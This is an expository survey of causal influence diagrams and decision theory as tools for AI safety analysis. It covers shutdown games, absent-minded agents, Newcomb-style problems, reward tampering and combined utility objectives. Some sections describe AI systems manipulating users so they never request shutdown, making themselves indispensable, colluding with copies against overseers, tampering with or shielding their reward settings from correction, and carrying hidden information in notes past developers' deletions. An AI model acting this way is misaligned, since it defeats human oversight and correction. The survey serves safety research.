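With perfect recall, the shipping example meets this criterion, because the system knows both the shipping decision and the test result when it decides whether to withdraw the code. Knowing only that the code shipped would not be enough. The shipping decision is a collider between its rule and the test result, so observing it opens a path from the rule to utility through the test result and the correctness of the code. Shipping is good evidence of a passing result only if the system ships just the code that passes.

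Every diagram with perfect recall is soluble, and so are some diagrams without it. For example, in a Markov decision process, the agent needs to observe only the current state when choosing each action, because earlier decision rules affect later rewards only through that state.

Nilsson and Lauritzen solve a soluble diagram by working backwards. They find the best rule for the last decision, turn that decision into a chance node that follows the rule, and repeat the procedure for the decision before it. We solved the perfect-recall version of the shipping problem above the same way, first working out when to withdraw code and then what to ship.

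### Two decisions that cannot see each other

A small game shows what can go wrong without solubility. One agent makes two decisions, and neither decision observes the other. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each and receives this utility:

| | Second choice 0 | Second choice 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First choice 1 | 0 | 2 |

The optimal policy is to choose 1 both times, which scores 2. An agent that chooses 0 both times scores 1, and changing either choice alone lowers its score to 0. It can improve only by changing both decision rules together.

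Randomising doesn't remove the trap. If the agent chooses 1 with probability p at one decision and q at the other, its expected utility is

E[U] = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Raising either p or q helps only if the other is greater than ⅓. A learning process that makes small improvements to both rules will therefore settle on choosing 0 twice if both probabilities start below ⅓.

The same problem affects single policy updating, a common algorithm for limited-memory diagrams. *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (2013) describes the procedure, which starts with any strategy, replaces one rule at a time with the best rule given the others, and stops when no single replacement raises expected utility. If the game starts with a first choice of 0 and a second choice of 1, the result depends on which choice is updated first. Starting with the first choice gives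 1 and 1, while starting with the second gives 0 and 0. The forgetful shipping system can also get stuck. If it ships only what passes and ignores complaints, it scores 5.1. Changing either rule alone lowers the score, but changing both raises it to 5.16.

If the agent can observe its first choice when making its second, the diagram becomes soluble. Working backwards, the agent should choose 1 after 1 and 0 after 0, so it should start with 1. The highest attainable score stays the same, but solving one decision at a time is now guaranteed to reach it.

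Folding also finds the optimum, by comparing all four pairs of choices at once. However, an analyst who predicts an agent's behaviour by fixing the second choice at 0 has assumed part of that behaviour, and 0 then looks like the right first choice.

### Which information results survive

Van Merwijk and colleagues took the complete test for requisite observations in one-decision diagrams and extended it to soluble diagrams with any number of decisions. Deleting one nonrequisite link can make another nonrequisite, so one repeats the test until no more links can be deleted. An observation of a chance node can be material if and only if its link remains.

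The one-decision proof does not directly extend to a sequence of decisions. It relies on a model in which the agent must observe a hidden coin and pass its value on to the utility node. With two decisions in a row, the agent may also observe the coin at the later decision and pass on its value then, so it no longer needs to observe the coin at the earlier one.

Van Merwijk and colleagues give the later decision a task of its own. There are two secret bits, and the earlier decision determines which one the later decision sees. The later decision then names a position, first or second, and states the bit at that position. The agent scores one point if the stated bit is right and another if the position matches the coin. To guarantee a score of 2, the earlier decision must reveal the bit at the position that matches the coin, which requires seeing the coin. If the earlier decision can't see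 the coin, it reveals the wrong bit half the time and the later decision has to guess, so the best expected score is 1.75. With more decisions, the proof arranges such tasks in a tree and solves them backwards, which is why it needs solubility.

They apply the test to a process in which a human suggests an action at each step and an AI system chooses what to do. The human's suggestions can have positive value of information. This result makes precise an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from orders. They leave response incentives and instrumental control incentives in settings with several decisions to future work.

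The result does not cover memories of the agent's own decisions or insoluble diagrams. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) starts from a simple case that no earlier test could settle. One decision observes a coin, a later decision observes only the earlier decision, and the agent scores 1 if the later decision matches the coin. The agent can always score 1 by matching its earlier decision to the coin and then repeating that decision. If it forgets the earlier decision, its expected score is at most 0.5. The diagram is insoluble because the same earlier decision can indicate heads or tails, depending on the rule the agent used to make it.

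Carey and colleagues generalise this example to a wide class of graphs in which any observation can be material. This shows that one condition of Lee and Bareinboim's test, the most powerful known, is necessary. It was still unknown whether the test's other conditions are also necessary.

It is hard to prove that an observation can be material because decisions can carry messages as well as serve their ordinary purpose. The proof has to keep the hidden value from leaking to the decision by another route. In one graph, Carey and colleagues prevent the leak by adding noise to a copy of the value. The agent then scores 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. But when they add two more decisions to the graph, the agent can score the maximum of 11 without the observation. One of the new decisions copies or reverses the other, depending on the hidden value. Neither reveals the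 value alone, but the agent can recover it at the final decision by checking whether the two agree. Nobody had found a general way to block such codes. Nor had anyone found a graph where blocking them is provably impossible even though the known test fails to rule the observation out.

### How hard the calculations are

How hard a problem with perfect recall is to solve depends on how it is represented. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that such problems can be solved in polynomial time when the input is a decision tree. But the tree can be exponentially larger than the influence diagram for the same problem.

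The NP-completeness result for simple limited-memory diagrams, mentioned earlier, applies even when every decision is made without observing anything. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* illustrates this with a game in which people in separate rooms each add a ball to an urn or remove one, without knowing what the others did, and try to leave the urn empty. Each person's policy is a fixed choice. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the paper's algorithm still found exact solutions to randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ strategies.

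Approximate solutions are sometimes easier to find. Mauá and colleagues show that an algorithm can get as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time if the number of values per variable is limited and the graph is close enough to a tree. Without a limit on the number of values, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximation unless P = NP. Some kinds of forgetting also add little difficulty. In games with A-loss recall, players lose information only by forgetting their own actions, and these games take polynomial time to solve. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) extends this class.

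In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measured how much an agent could gain from perfect recall and found that the gain can be arbitrarily large. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (October 2026) looked more broadly at the value of extra information in decision trees whose payoffs are not yet known. They divided the best expected payoff with the information by the best without it, and took the largest ratio that any nonnegative payoffs could produce.

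One example is a buyer who can't tell good used cars from bad ones, where half the cars on offer are good. Buying a good car and declining a bad one are each worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. A perfect inspection doubles the buyer's expected payoff from ½ to 1, and no other nonnegative payoffs give a larger ratio.

Deciding whether this ratio reaches a given threshold is NP-complete when an agent with perfect recall gains perfect information. The problem is harder when a forgetful agent gains perfect recall. It is then complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that adds a second layer of search to NP, so the solvers that often work well on NP problems cannot handle it directly. Even approximating the ratio roughly is NP-hard in this case. The ratio for perfect information is always a whole number, while the ratio for recall can be a fraction such as 5/2.

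The graphical tests also allow for any payoffs, but they are fast because they only check whether an observation could matter at all, which is a much simpler problem. A safety analyst who wants to know how much an agent could gain by keeping its records faces the harder problem. The 2026 results also assume that the analyst has the whole decision tree, which would be too large to write down for a long task.

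### Shutdown games

Some safety questions make sense only with more than one decision. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, consider a future chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might talk the user out of asking it to stop, or it might receive the request and carry on in a new window. They model this with the following path, in a structure that Carey's thesis calls a shutdown game:

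D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

D₁ is what the system does before the human responds, H is whether the human requests shutdown, D₂ is how the system reacts, S is whether it actually shuts down, and U is the human's utility. D₁ affects whether the human requests shutdown, and the system observes H before choosing D₂. This can't be drawn with one decision, because the request would have to come both before and after it.

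Carey and Everitt combine three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the system shuts down if someone sets the request to "shut down", even if that request would never occur in normal use.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue has lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** shutting the system down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

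Together, these conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is not negative. When continuing looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The outcome is therefore at least as good on average as always shutting down, which caution ensures is at least neutral.

Without the vigilance condition, an obedient chatbot could deceive the user into never asking it to stop. Without the caution condition, it could make itself so indispensable that even a well-informed user would not dare to shut it down.

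The definition of obedience uses an intervention because a system could otherwise satisfy the definition by preventing the request. A context in which the request arrives would then have probability zero, so optimality alone would not determine the system's response there.

The two decisions also distinguish a system that obeys the user from one that only does what is good for them. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what they want and then does the opposite of what they say. It shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user's values changed so that they just wanted the chatbot to obey, it would leave them worse off than if it had shut down. An obedient system and a vigilant user together prevent this kind of failure, as long as the change in values doesn't also make the user less vigilant.

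One proposed remedy, utility indifference, compensates the system for the reward it loses when it is told to shut down. At D₁ the system then acts as if no shutdown request could come. It has no reason to prevent the request or prepare for it, and it might create other agents that will not stop. Causal indifference makes the system plan for both possible instructions as if its actions could not affect which one it receives. The system therefore has a reason to stay able to shut down, but still no reason to keep the human well informed. Carey and Everitt's algorithm imposes all three conditions as constraints, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility, which designers don't know. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating the conditions with methods such as AI debate, interpretability tools and penalties for irreversible effects.

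One proposal for an agent that can receive a shutdown request at any moment is to draw a separate two-decision problem for each step. D₂ is the decision at that step, when the agent has to respond to any request, and D₁ combines all earlier decisions into one node.

### Long-running agents with limited context

Folding the past is harmless if the agent remembers it. But a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a long task, developers may drop older text or have the model replace it with a summary, so the model makes later decisions without some of its earlier observations. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that there are often reasons to build AI agents that forget, or to model them as if they did. For example, parts of a highly distributed agent may have to act before learning what happened elsewhere, and developers may want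 to test an agent in simulations.

A model of such agents has to include how memories form instead of assuming perfect recall. The usual model of an agent with incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process, assumes that the agent combines everything it has seen into correct probabilities for the current state. Benthall and Lujan drop this assumption. Their structural causal decision processes include memory formation and can attach a penalty to it, so it may be optimal for an agent to remember less.

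If the agent writes its own notes, what to write is another decision. Suppose a coding agent sees a test result, writes a note, loses the test log and later decides whether to ship from the note alone. This problem has the same structure as the one where the agent copies a coin and then copies itself. The word "fine" in the note may mean that all tests passed or that only minor ones failed, depending on the rule the agent followed when writing it. The diagram is insoluble, so the complete test for value of information doesn't apply, and improving the note-writing and note-reading rules one at a time may leave the agent with a poor code for its notes.

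The notes also matter to a developer who wants to keep some information out of a later decision. Deleting the information from the context removes one link, but the agent can still carry it in its notes, in file names or in the order of its actions. If the diagram includes these earlier choices, Carey's method of treating them as chance nodes shows that a path remains from the information to the later decision. If the modeller leaves them out, the graphical test may rule out a response that the agent can still make.

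## When a policy is copied or predicted

A diagram with one decision node assumes that the agent's policy affects the world only through that decision. In the code example, the probability of a complete course of events is P(y) · P(t | y) · π(d | t). Only the last factor depends on the policy π, so the agent can pick the best option in each context separately.

If an agent uses the same policy in several places, π appears in the product more than once. If someone predicts the policy and acts on the prediction, the environment's probabilities also depend on π. Each case is the subject of a well-known puzzle in game theory and philosophy.

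### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver sitting in a bar, planning the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), and the second leads home (4). A driver who takes neither exit spends the night at a motel (1). The two exits look the same, and at either one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed the other.

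The driver therefore has to follow the same rule at both. "Always exit" yields 0 and "always continue" yields 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p, making a fresh random choice at each junction. The chance of taking the second exit is p(1 − p) and the chance of passing both is p², so

E[U] = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when the probability of continuing at each junction is p = ⅔. Even tossing a fair coin at each junction yields 1.25, more than either deterministic rule. Randomising once in the bar between "always exit" and "always continue" does not help, because it only averages their payoffs of 0 and 1, and neither rule lets the driver continue at the first junction and exit at the second, which is the only way home.

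Ordinary decision nodes give the wrong answer here:

| Diagram | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|
| One decision, which both junctions copy | 1 |
| Two decisions, each with its own rule | 4 |
| One rule, with a fresh draw at each junction | 4/3 |

With two decision nodes, the driver can plan to continue at the first junction and exit at the second, even if there is no information link between the nodes. Leaving out the link means that the driver forgets what happened at the first junction, but the driver in the puzzle also can't tell the two junctions apart.

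*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forgetfulness from absent-mindedness and shows that an ordinary influence diagram can look the same for both. In its example of forgetfulness, Bob submits a move in advance and later has to confirm it without remembering what it was. In its example of absent-mindedness, he sees a coin lying heads up and can't remember whether he has already had his turn. Both games have the same nodes and arrows, and the difference appears only when the diagram includes a node for each decision rule. Forgetful Bob has a separate rule for each decision, while absent-minded Bob has one rule with arrows to both decisions and draws from it independently each time. Perfect recall rules out absent-mindedness, because a later decision then always has more observations than an earlier one and cannot use the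 same rule.

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* represents the driver with ordinary nodes, using a decision node for the choice of rule and a chance node for what happens at each junction. The driver's options are then the possible values of p, and the best is ⅔. The choice itself is no longer random, because the chance nodes now contain the randomness.

Piccione and Rubinstein also prove a general result, which they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. Some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomised one unless the problem involves absent-mindedness, in which case payoffs can be chosen that make randomising strictly better. More generally, *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) treats such problems as maximising a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. For an ordinary single decision, the polynomial has no squares or products of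 those probabilities. The driver's polynomial includes the term −3p², and it peaks at a value of p between the deterministic policies p = 0 and p = 1.

### Second thoughts at a junction

The calculation above gives the best plan for a driver who is still in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein ask whether the driver would stick to a plan on the road. Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise and plans to continue. On reaching a junction, the driver thinks it seems equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2, more than the 1 from continuing. The driver now wants to change the plan, even though reaching a junction was always certain. But a driver who would exit at any junction never gets past the first, where exiting is a mistake.

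Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability ⅔ reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so the probability of being at the first is 0.6. If the driver can now reset p for this junction and any later one, expected utility is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = ⅓, not ⅔. The only plan that this kind of review would not change is to continue with probability 4/9, which had an expected payoff of only about 1.19 when evaluated in the bar.

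Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that a driver at a junction controls only what happens there and has to take the behaviour at the other junction as given. If the driver continues at the other junction with probability ⅔, continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

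Itzhak Gilboa instead treats the driver as two agents, either of whom may come first. If both must behave alike, their equilibrium matches the original plan. But there is another equilibrium, unavailable to a single absent-minded driver, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues comes first and the other then gets home.

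In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein deny that there is one correct analysis. The model doesn't specify whether the driver can change the plan at a junction, or how long a change would last. The usual definition of an optimal policy compares whole policies in advance, which gives ⅔. It doesn't cover how an agent should reason once it is carrying out a policy.

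### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the policy acts only once, but someone has already predicted what it will do. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right in 99% of previous cases has already put the million in the opaque box if they predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

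One way to compare the options is to condition on the choice, treating it as evidence about the prediction:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, conditioning on the choice gives a higher expected payoff for taking only one box whenever that accuracy is above 50.05%.

The other way is to intervene on the choice. The money is already in place, so changing the choice does not change the probability q that the opaque box is full:

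- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever q is.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws one diagram for conditioning on a choice and a causal diagram for intervening on it. In both, the choice D and the prediction P have arrows to the payoff U. The conditioning diagram also has an arrow D → P, which represents a correlation, not a cause. The causal diagram cannot contain this arrow, because choosing now does not change an earlier prediction. It cannot contain P → D either, because changing the prediction would not change the choice. Instead, it has a node for the person's predisposition, with arrows to both D and P. Observing the choice therefore gives information about the predisposition, and so about the prediction. Intervening on the choice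 cuts the arrow from the predisposition to D, so the choice no longer carries that information.

Neither diagram is an influence diagram, because both assign probabilities to the decision. If a modeller draws D as an ordinary decision node with no probabilities, taking one box is optimal when the diagram has an arrow D → P, and taking both is optimal when it doesn't. A causal influence diagram has to leave the arrow out, so anyone who uses one has already chosen taking both boxes as the answer.

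### A node for the policy

A mechanised causal graph gives every variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a chance node is its probability table, and the mechanism of a decision is the policy. MacDermott and colleagues mark mechanisms with a tilde, so D̃ is the policy behind D. Their graph for Newcomb's problem has these arrows:

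- D̃ → D
- P̃ → P
- D̃ → P̃
- D → U and P → U

The arrow D̃ → P̃ means that the way the predictor predicts depends on the person's policy. It replaces the predisposition node.

The same graph supports three calculations. Conditioning on D gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Intervening on D cuts the arrow D̃ → D, which makes taking both boxes worth $1,000 more than taking one. Intervening on D̃ changes both the choice and the prediction, so the expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

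When we model a choice as a single ordinary decision node, we assume that the policy has only one outgoing arrow, to its own decision. The best action and the best policy then match. The absent-minded driver's policy has arrows to two decisions, and the policy in Newcomb's problem has one arrow to its decision and another to the predictor's mechanism.

The policy node also prevents a cycle in a version of the problem where both boxes are transparent. Here the person sees the prediction's result before choosing, so P has an information link to D. If the prediction also depended on D, the arrows would form a loop. The story would also be inconsistent, because a person could make every prediction wrong by taking one box exactly when the million was missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the policy. The predictor fills the second box if it predicts that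 the person would take only that box if they saw it was full.

Choosing the best option in each context separately now gives a poor policy, because the policy affects how often each context occurs. Someone who sees a full box gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. But people who would do that find the box full only 1% of the time, so their policy is worth $11,000. Taking only the second box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

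The version of the formalism in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* does not allow the arrow D̃ → P̃, because extra arrows may point only to decision rules and the mechanisms of chance nodes are fixed. A predictor in that framework has to be a second player, whose decision rule can respond to the first player's.

### Which calculation to use

Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, and causal decision theory intervenes on it. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function wherever that function runs. MacDermott and colleagues represent functional decision theory as an intervention on the policy node.

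They add a third test, in which two agents with identical source code play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other does, each agent does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here it matters what intervening on the policy means. Under a physical reading, the intervention changes the policy that one agent's code produces, but not its twin's. Under a logical reading, it changes what the code produces everywhere, including the twin's policy.

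| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Causal, choosing a policy | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Under "Causal, choosing a policy", the intervention on the policy is physical, and the agent does not update on what it observes. MacDermott and colleagues call this lack of updating "updatelessness". Functional decision theory is also updateless, but it uses the logical reading of the intervention instead of the physical one. In the transparent Newcomb problem, "one box" refers to what the agent does when it sees the million.

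Defenders of causal decision theory argue that the contents of the boxes are already settled, and that it seems bizarre to choose an action for anything but its effects. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes causal decision theory as the academic standard, but objects that it recommends low-scoring actions in problems where high scores are possible. In Newcomb's problem, evidential agents nearly always leave with a million dollars, while causal agents almost never do. A causal decision theorist can reply that each agent who won the million would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. If the boxes are transparent, evidential agents also usually leave with only $1,000, and both kinds of agent would pay to commit themselves in advance to taking only one box.

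The theories also need different information. Evidential decision theory needs only observations of what similar agents chose and received. Causal decision theory needs the results of an experiment that assigns choices the predictor could not have foreseen. Nobody can yet say how to find the probabilities that functional decision theory requires, even in principle, because there is no formal theory of logical causation. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute. It gives the same answers to all three problems and needs only correlations between policies and outcomes.

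### Copies, training and incentives

MacDermott and colleagues point out that people can duplicate an AI system's weights or let other agents inspect them. This matters for proposals that use several AI systems to police one another. Some of these proposals rely on mutual defection, where each system does best by exposing the others. Systems that follow functional or evidential decision theory might instead cooperate with their copies against their overseers. Earlier work on incentives in influence diagrams assumed causal decision theory, and agents that follow other theories can have different incentives.

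Training also connects policies to the world. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right for cheese. If someone moves the cheese to the other side on every trial, the mouse learns to go the other way. If someone moves it only once, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse follows its old policy and misses the cheese. In a mechanised graph, moving the cheese on every trial is an intervention on a mechanism, which the policy can respond to, while moving it once is an intervention on an ordinary variable.

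By this definition, the training process that produces a reinforcement learning policy is an agent, but the policy itself usually is not once its weights are frozen, because it no longer adapts. Response incentives, by contrast, concern interventions that leave the policy fixed, so they do not show how retraining would change it.

Kenton and colleagues use this distinction to criticise the redesigned content recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks. Its ordinary diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. But if developers train the click predictor on users who have already seen recommended posts, a change in how posts influence people changes the predictor, which changes the reward and the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph shows this as a path from the mechanism for influenced opinions, through the mechanism for reward, to the policy. A predictor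 built differently might not create this path, even though the ordinary diagram would be the same.

They conclude that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. The recommender trained on past clicks fails this condition, and so does Newcomb's problem, where an arrow enters the predictor's mechanism.

An agent's policy can also affect its utility even when its decision does not. Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which one agent's decision affects only a second agent's utility, while the second agent's decision affects both agents' utilities. The second agent adapts its policy to the first's, so the first could gain by adopting a policy that leads the second to respond favourably. Their method for identifying agents assumes that no agent reasons this way, and it wrongly classifies the first agent's decision as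 a chance node. Which learning systems would exploit this influence was an open question.

Including mechanism nodes is also a modelling choice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent in the mouse example when the graph includes mechanism nodes but not when it omits them, though the causal model is essentially the same. It proposes an alternative that uses ordinary causal graphs and measures the degree to which a system is goal-directed.

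## Treating everything the agent values as one utility node

A modeller also chooses how to draw an agent's values. Using one utility node means assuming that a single real number measures how good each outcome is, that the agent maximises the expected value of this number, and that one node contains everything that contributes to it. Each assumption can fail without the others. An agent that cares only about its worst possible score has one number for each outcome but doesn't maximise that number's expected value. Another agent might maximise the expected sum of a speed score and an accuracy score, but a modeller can give each score its own node.

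### Merging and splitting utility nodes

An agent with several utility nodes maximises the expected value of their sum, so a modeller can always merge them. The merged node U = U₁ + U₂ has all the parents of U₁ and U₂. Each policy has the same expected utility as before, so the optimal policies stay the same. But the merged graph no longer shows that the utility is a sum, and some conclusions depend on that.

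Suppose a system sees which of two clients ordered some code (X) before choosing one of two formats for it (D). The client determines the fee (U₁), and the format determines the maintenance cost (U₂). Because D affects only U₂, which does not depend on the client, we can tell from the graph alone that X is useless for choosing D, whatever the numbers are. If we merge U₁ and U₂ into a single node U, both X and D have arrows into U. The direct path X → U is open, so X appears requisite.

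Whether X is actually useful now depends on the function inside the node. Let X and D each be +1 or −1, with both clients equally likely:

- If U = X + D, the system should always choose D = 1. Its expected utility is 1 whether or not it sees the client.
- If U = X · D, each client needs a different format. The system scores 1 every time if it sees the client and averages 0 if it doesn't.

The merged graph fits both functions, while the split graph fits only the sum. A modeller can split U into one part for X and one for D only if changing the decision has the same effect on utility for every value of X:

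U(x, d) − U(x, d′) = U(x′, d) − U(x′, d′)

Raising D from −1 to 1 always increases the sum by 2, but it increases the product by 2 for one client and decreases it by 2 for the other.

Merging the utility nodes creates no new directed path from the decision through another variable to utility, so the test for instrumental control incentives gives the same result. But the link X → D now remains in the minimal reduction, so the graph admits a response incentive on the client. An analyst who saw only the merged diagram could not rule out that the system has reason to treat clients differently.

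With several decisions, merging can also hide that a problem is easy to solve. In a Markov decision process with a separate node for each reward, the current state contains all the information the agent needs about future rewards. If the modeller merges the rewards into one total, every past state has an arrow into that total. An earlier decision rule then gives information about the total that the current state does not contain, so the diagram fails the test for solubility. Working backwards would still find the optimal policy, but the graph no longer guarantees that it will.

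### Adding scores or taking the lowest

Some objectives combine their parts in ways other than addition. Friedl and colleagues, who prove impossibility theorems about systems that answer questions, mostly use one decision node and one utility node for the evaluation of the answer. They note that for a system trained to act in the real world, the training utility would combine this evaluation with the system's pretraining objective, for example by taking the minimum of the two.

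The form of the combination can change what the system does. Suppose it can give a confident guess, an honest partial answer, or a careful statement that it doesn't know:

| Option | Task score | Honesty score | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident guess | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Honest partial answer | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If only the guess and the partial answer are available, the guess has the higher sum and the partial answer has the higher minimum. A developer who prefers sums could get the partial answer by giving honesty a weight above 1.5. When all three options are available, no positive weights select the partial answer. The average of the guess and "I don't know" is (5, 5), which is higher on both scores than the partial answer's (4, 4), so at least one of them always has a higher weighted sum.

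A modeller can represent the minimum of the two scores by drawing each score as a chance node with an arrow into a single utility node. Two utility nodes would be wrong, because the agent would add them. Under a minimum, an extra point of honesty raises utility only when honesty is the lower score, so information about the task can help the agent decide how honest to be, as with the client and the format.

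The result also depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. A system that tosses a coin between the guess and "I don't know" averages 5 on both scores. The minimum of those averages is 5, higher than the 4 for the partial answer. But the minimum on each toss is 0, and a utility node's value is calculated for each outcome before averaging, so the coin toss has an expected utility of 0. An agent that maximised the minimum of its average scores would need to randomise, which an expected-utility maximiser with one decision never needs to do.

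However developers combine the scores, the result is a single objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent whose reward might count the unit tests it passes, reflect human ratings, follow a written constitution or combine all of these. The paper studies fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues such an objective does catastrophically badly unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Adding another score helps only to the extent that it adds such information.

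In the same model, random behaviour is safe because an agent needs competence to do serious damage. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. The argument depends on the assumption that competent pursuit of an arbitrary goal would leave the world far worse off than random behaviour. That is plausible for a superintelligent system that can rearrange its surroundings, but less plausible for an agent that can only edit one codebase.

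### What the utility node stands for

Even when the objective is a single number, the modeller has to decide which number to use. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this choice with a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program that computes the reward initially rewards rocks. The program has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also step on two squares that flip the settings between −1 and +1.

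Let S_t be the state at time t, A_t the action, and Θ_t the settings at that time. The reward the agent receives is R(S_t; Θ_t). The utility node could stand for the total of these rewards, but it could also stand for the total that the current settings would give, or for the reward the designers intended:

| Utility | Path through the settings | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward received | A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ | Sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
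| Reward by current settings, foreseeing changes | A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Reward by current settings, ignoring changes | None | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Intended reward | None | Visits the user early and collects diamonds |

An agent that maximises the reward it receives gains by changing the settings, because they directly determine its later rewards. This direct gain disappears if the agent judges future states by its current settings. But if it foresees that new settings would change its later actions, it has a reason to keep the old ones. For example, an agent that collects rocks now would start removing them after a correction to make room for diamonds, which is a loss by its current settings.

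The incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it would follow its current settings forever. It then has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the special squares. But it also does not protect its settings from accidents, because it treats every change to them as irrelevant to its plans.

An agent that maximises the intended reward can't tamper with it, because its actions don't affect what the designers intended. The agent never observes this reward and treats the user's corrections as evidence of it, so the designers have to specify how the two are related. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent also has an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, and might do so by forceful interrogation.

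These results need further assumptions about which arrows are missing from the diagram. For agents that use their current settings, one assumption is that the settings don't directly affect the rest of the world. Without this assumption, an agent whose reward function others can inspect might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Another assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, with no separate term for the settings themselves.

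A single utility node also misrepresents the agent that foresees changes, because each of its actions maximises a different utility, based on the settings at that moment. The paper therefore draws it as a series of different agents. Adding their utilities together would describe an agent different from all of them. In an ordinary Markov decision process, nothing distinguishes tampering from any other rewarded action. The special squares count as part of the reward function only because the modeller labels them that way.

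### Whether a single number is enough

The classic argument for using a single number is that an agent without one can pay money and gain nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any item for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to get C, then B, then A again, and end up three dollars poorer with the item it started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if it can compare every pair of options, its preferences contain no such cycles, and they satisfy two further conditions on gambles.

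AI researchers have argued that training will remove agents that suffer sure losses and leave expected-utility maximisers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts this argument but still adopts the standard assumption of expected-utility maximisation, calling it "undeniably a substantive assumption". Training penalises only the losses that occur in training, so cyclic preferences that nobody exploits there can survive. An agent without a utility function can also avoid some sure losses by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up.

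The parents of the utility node affect how much a modeller can predict by assuming that the agent maximises utility. If the node can depend on the whole history of states and actions, every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function, because the modeller can assign 1 to the histories in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to all others. Knowing only that the agent maximises some utility function then doesn't help the modeller predict what it will do.

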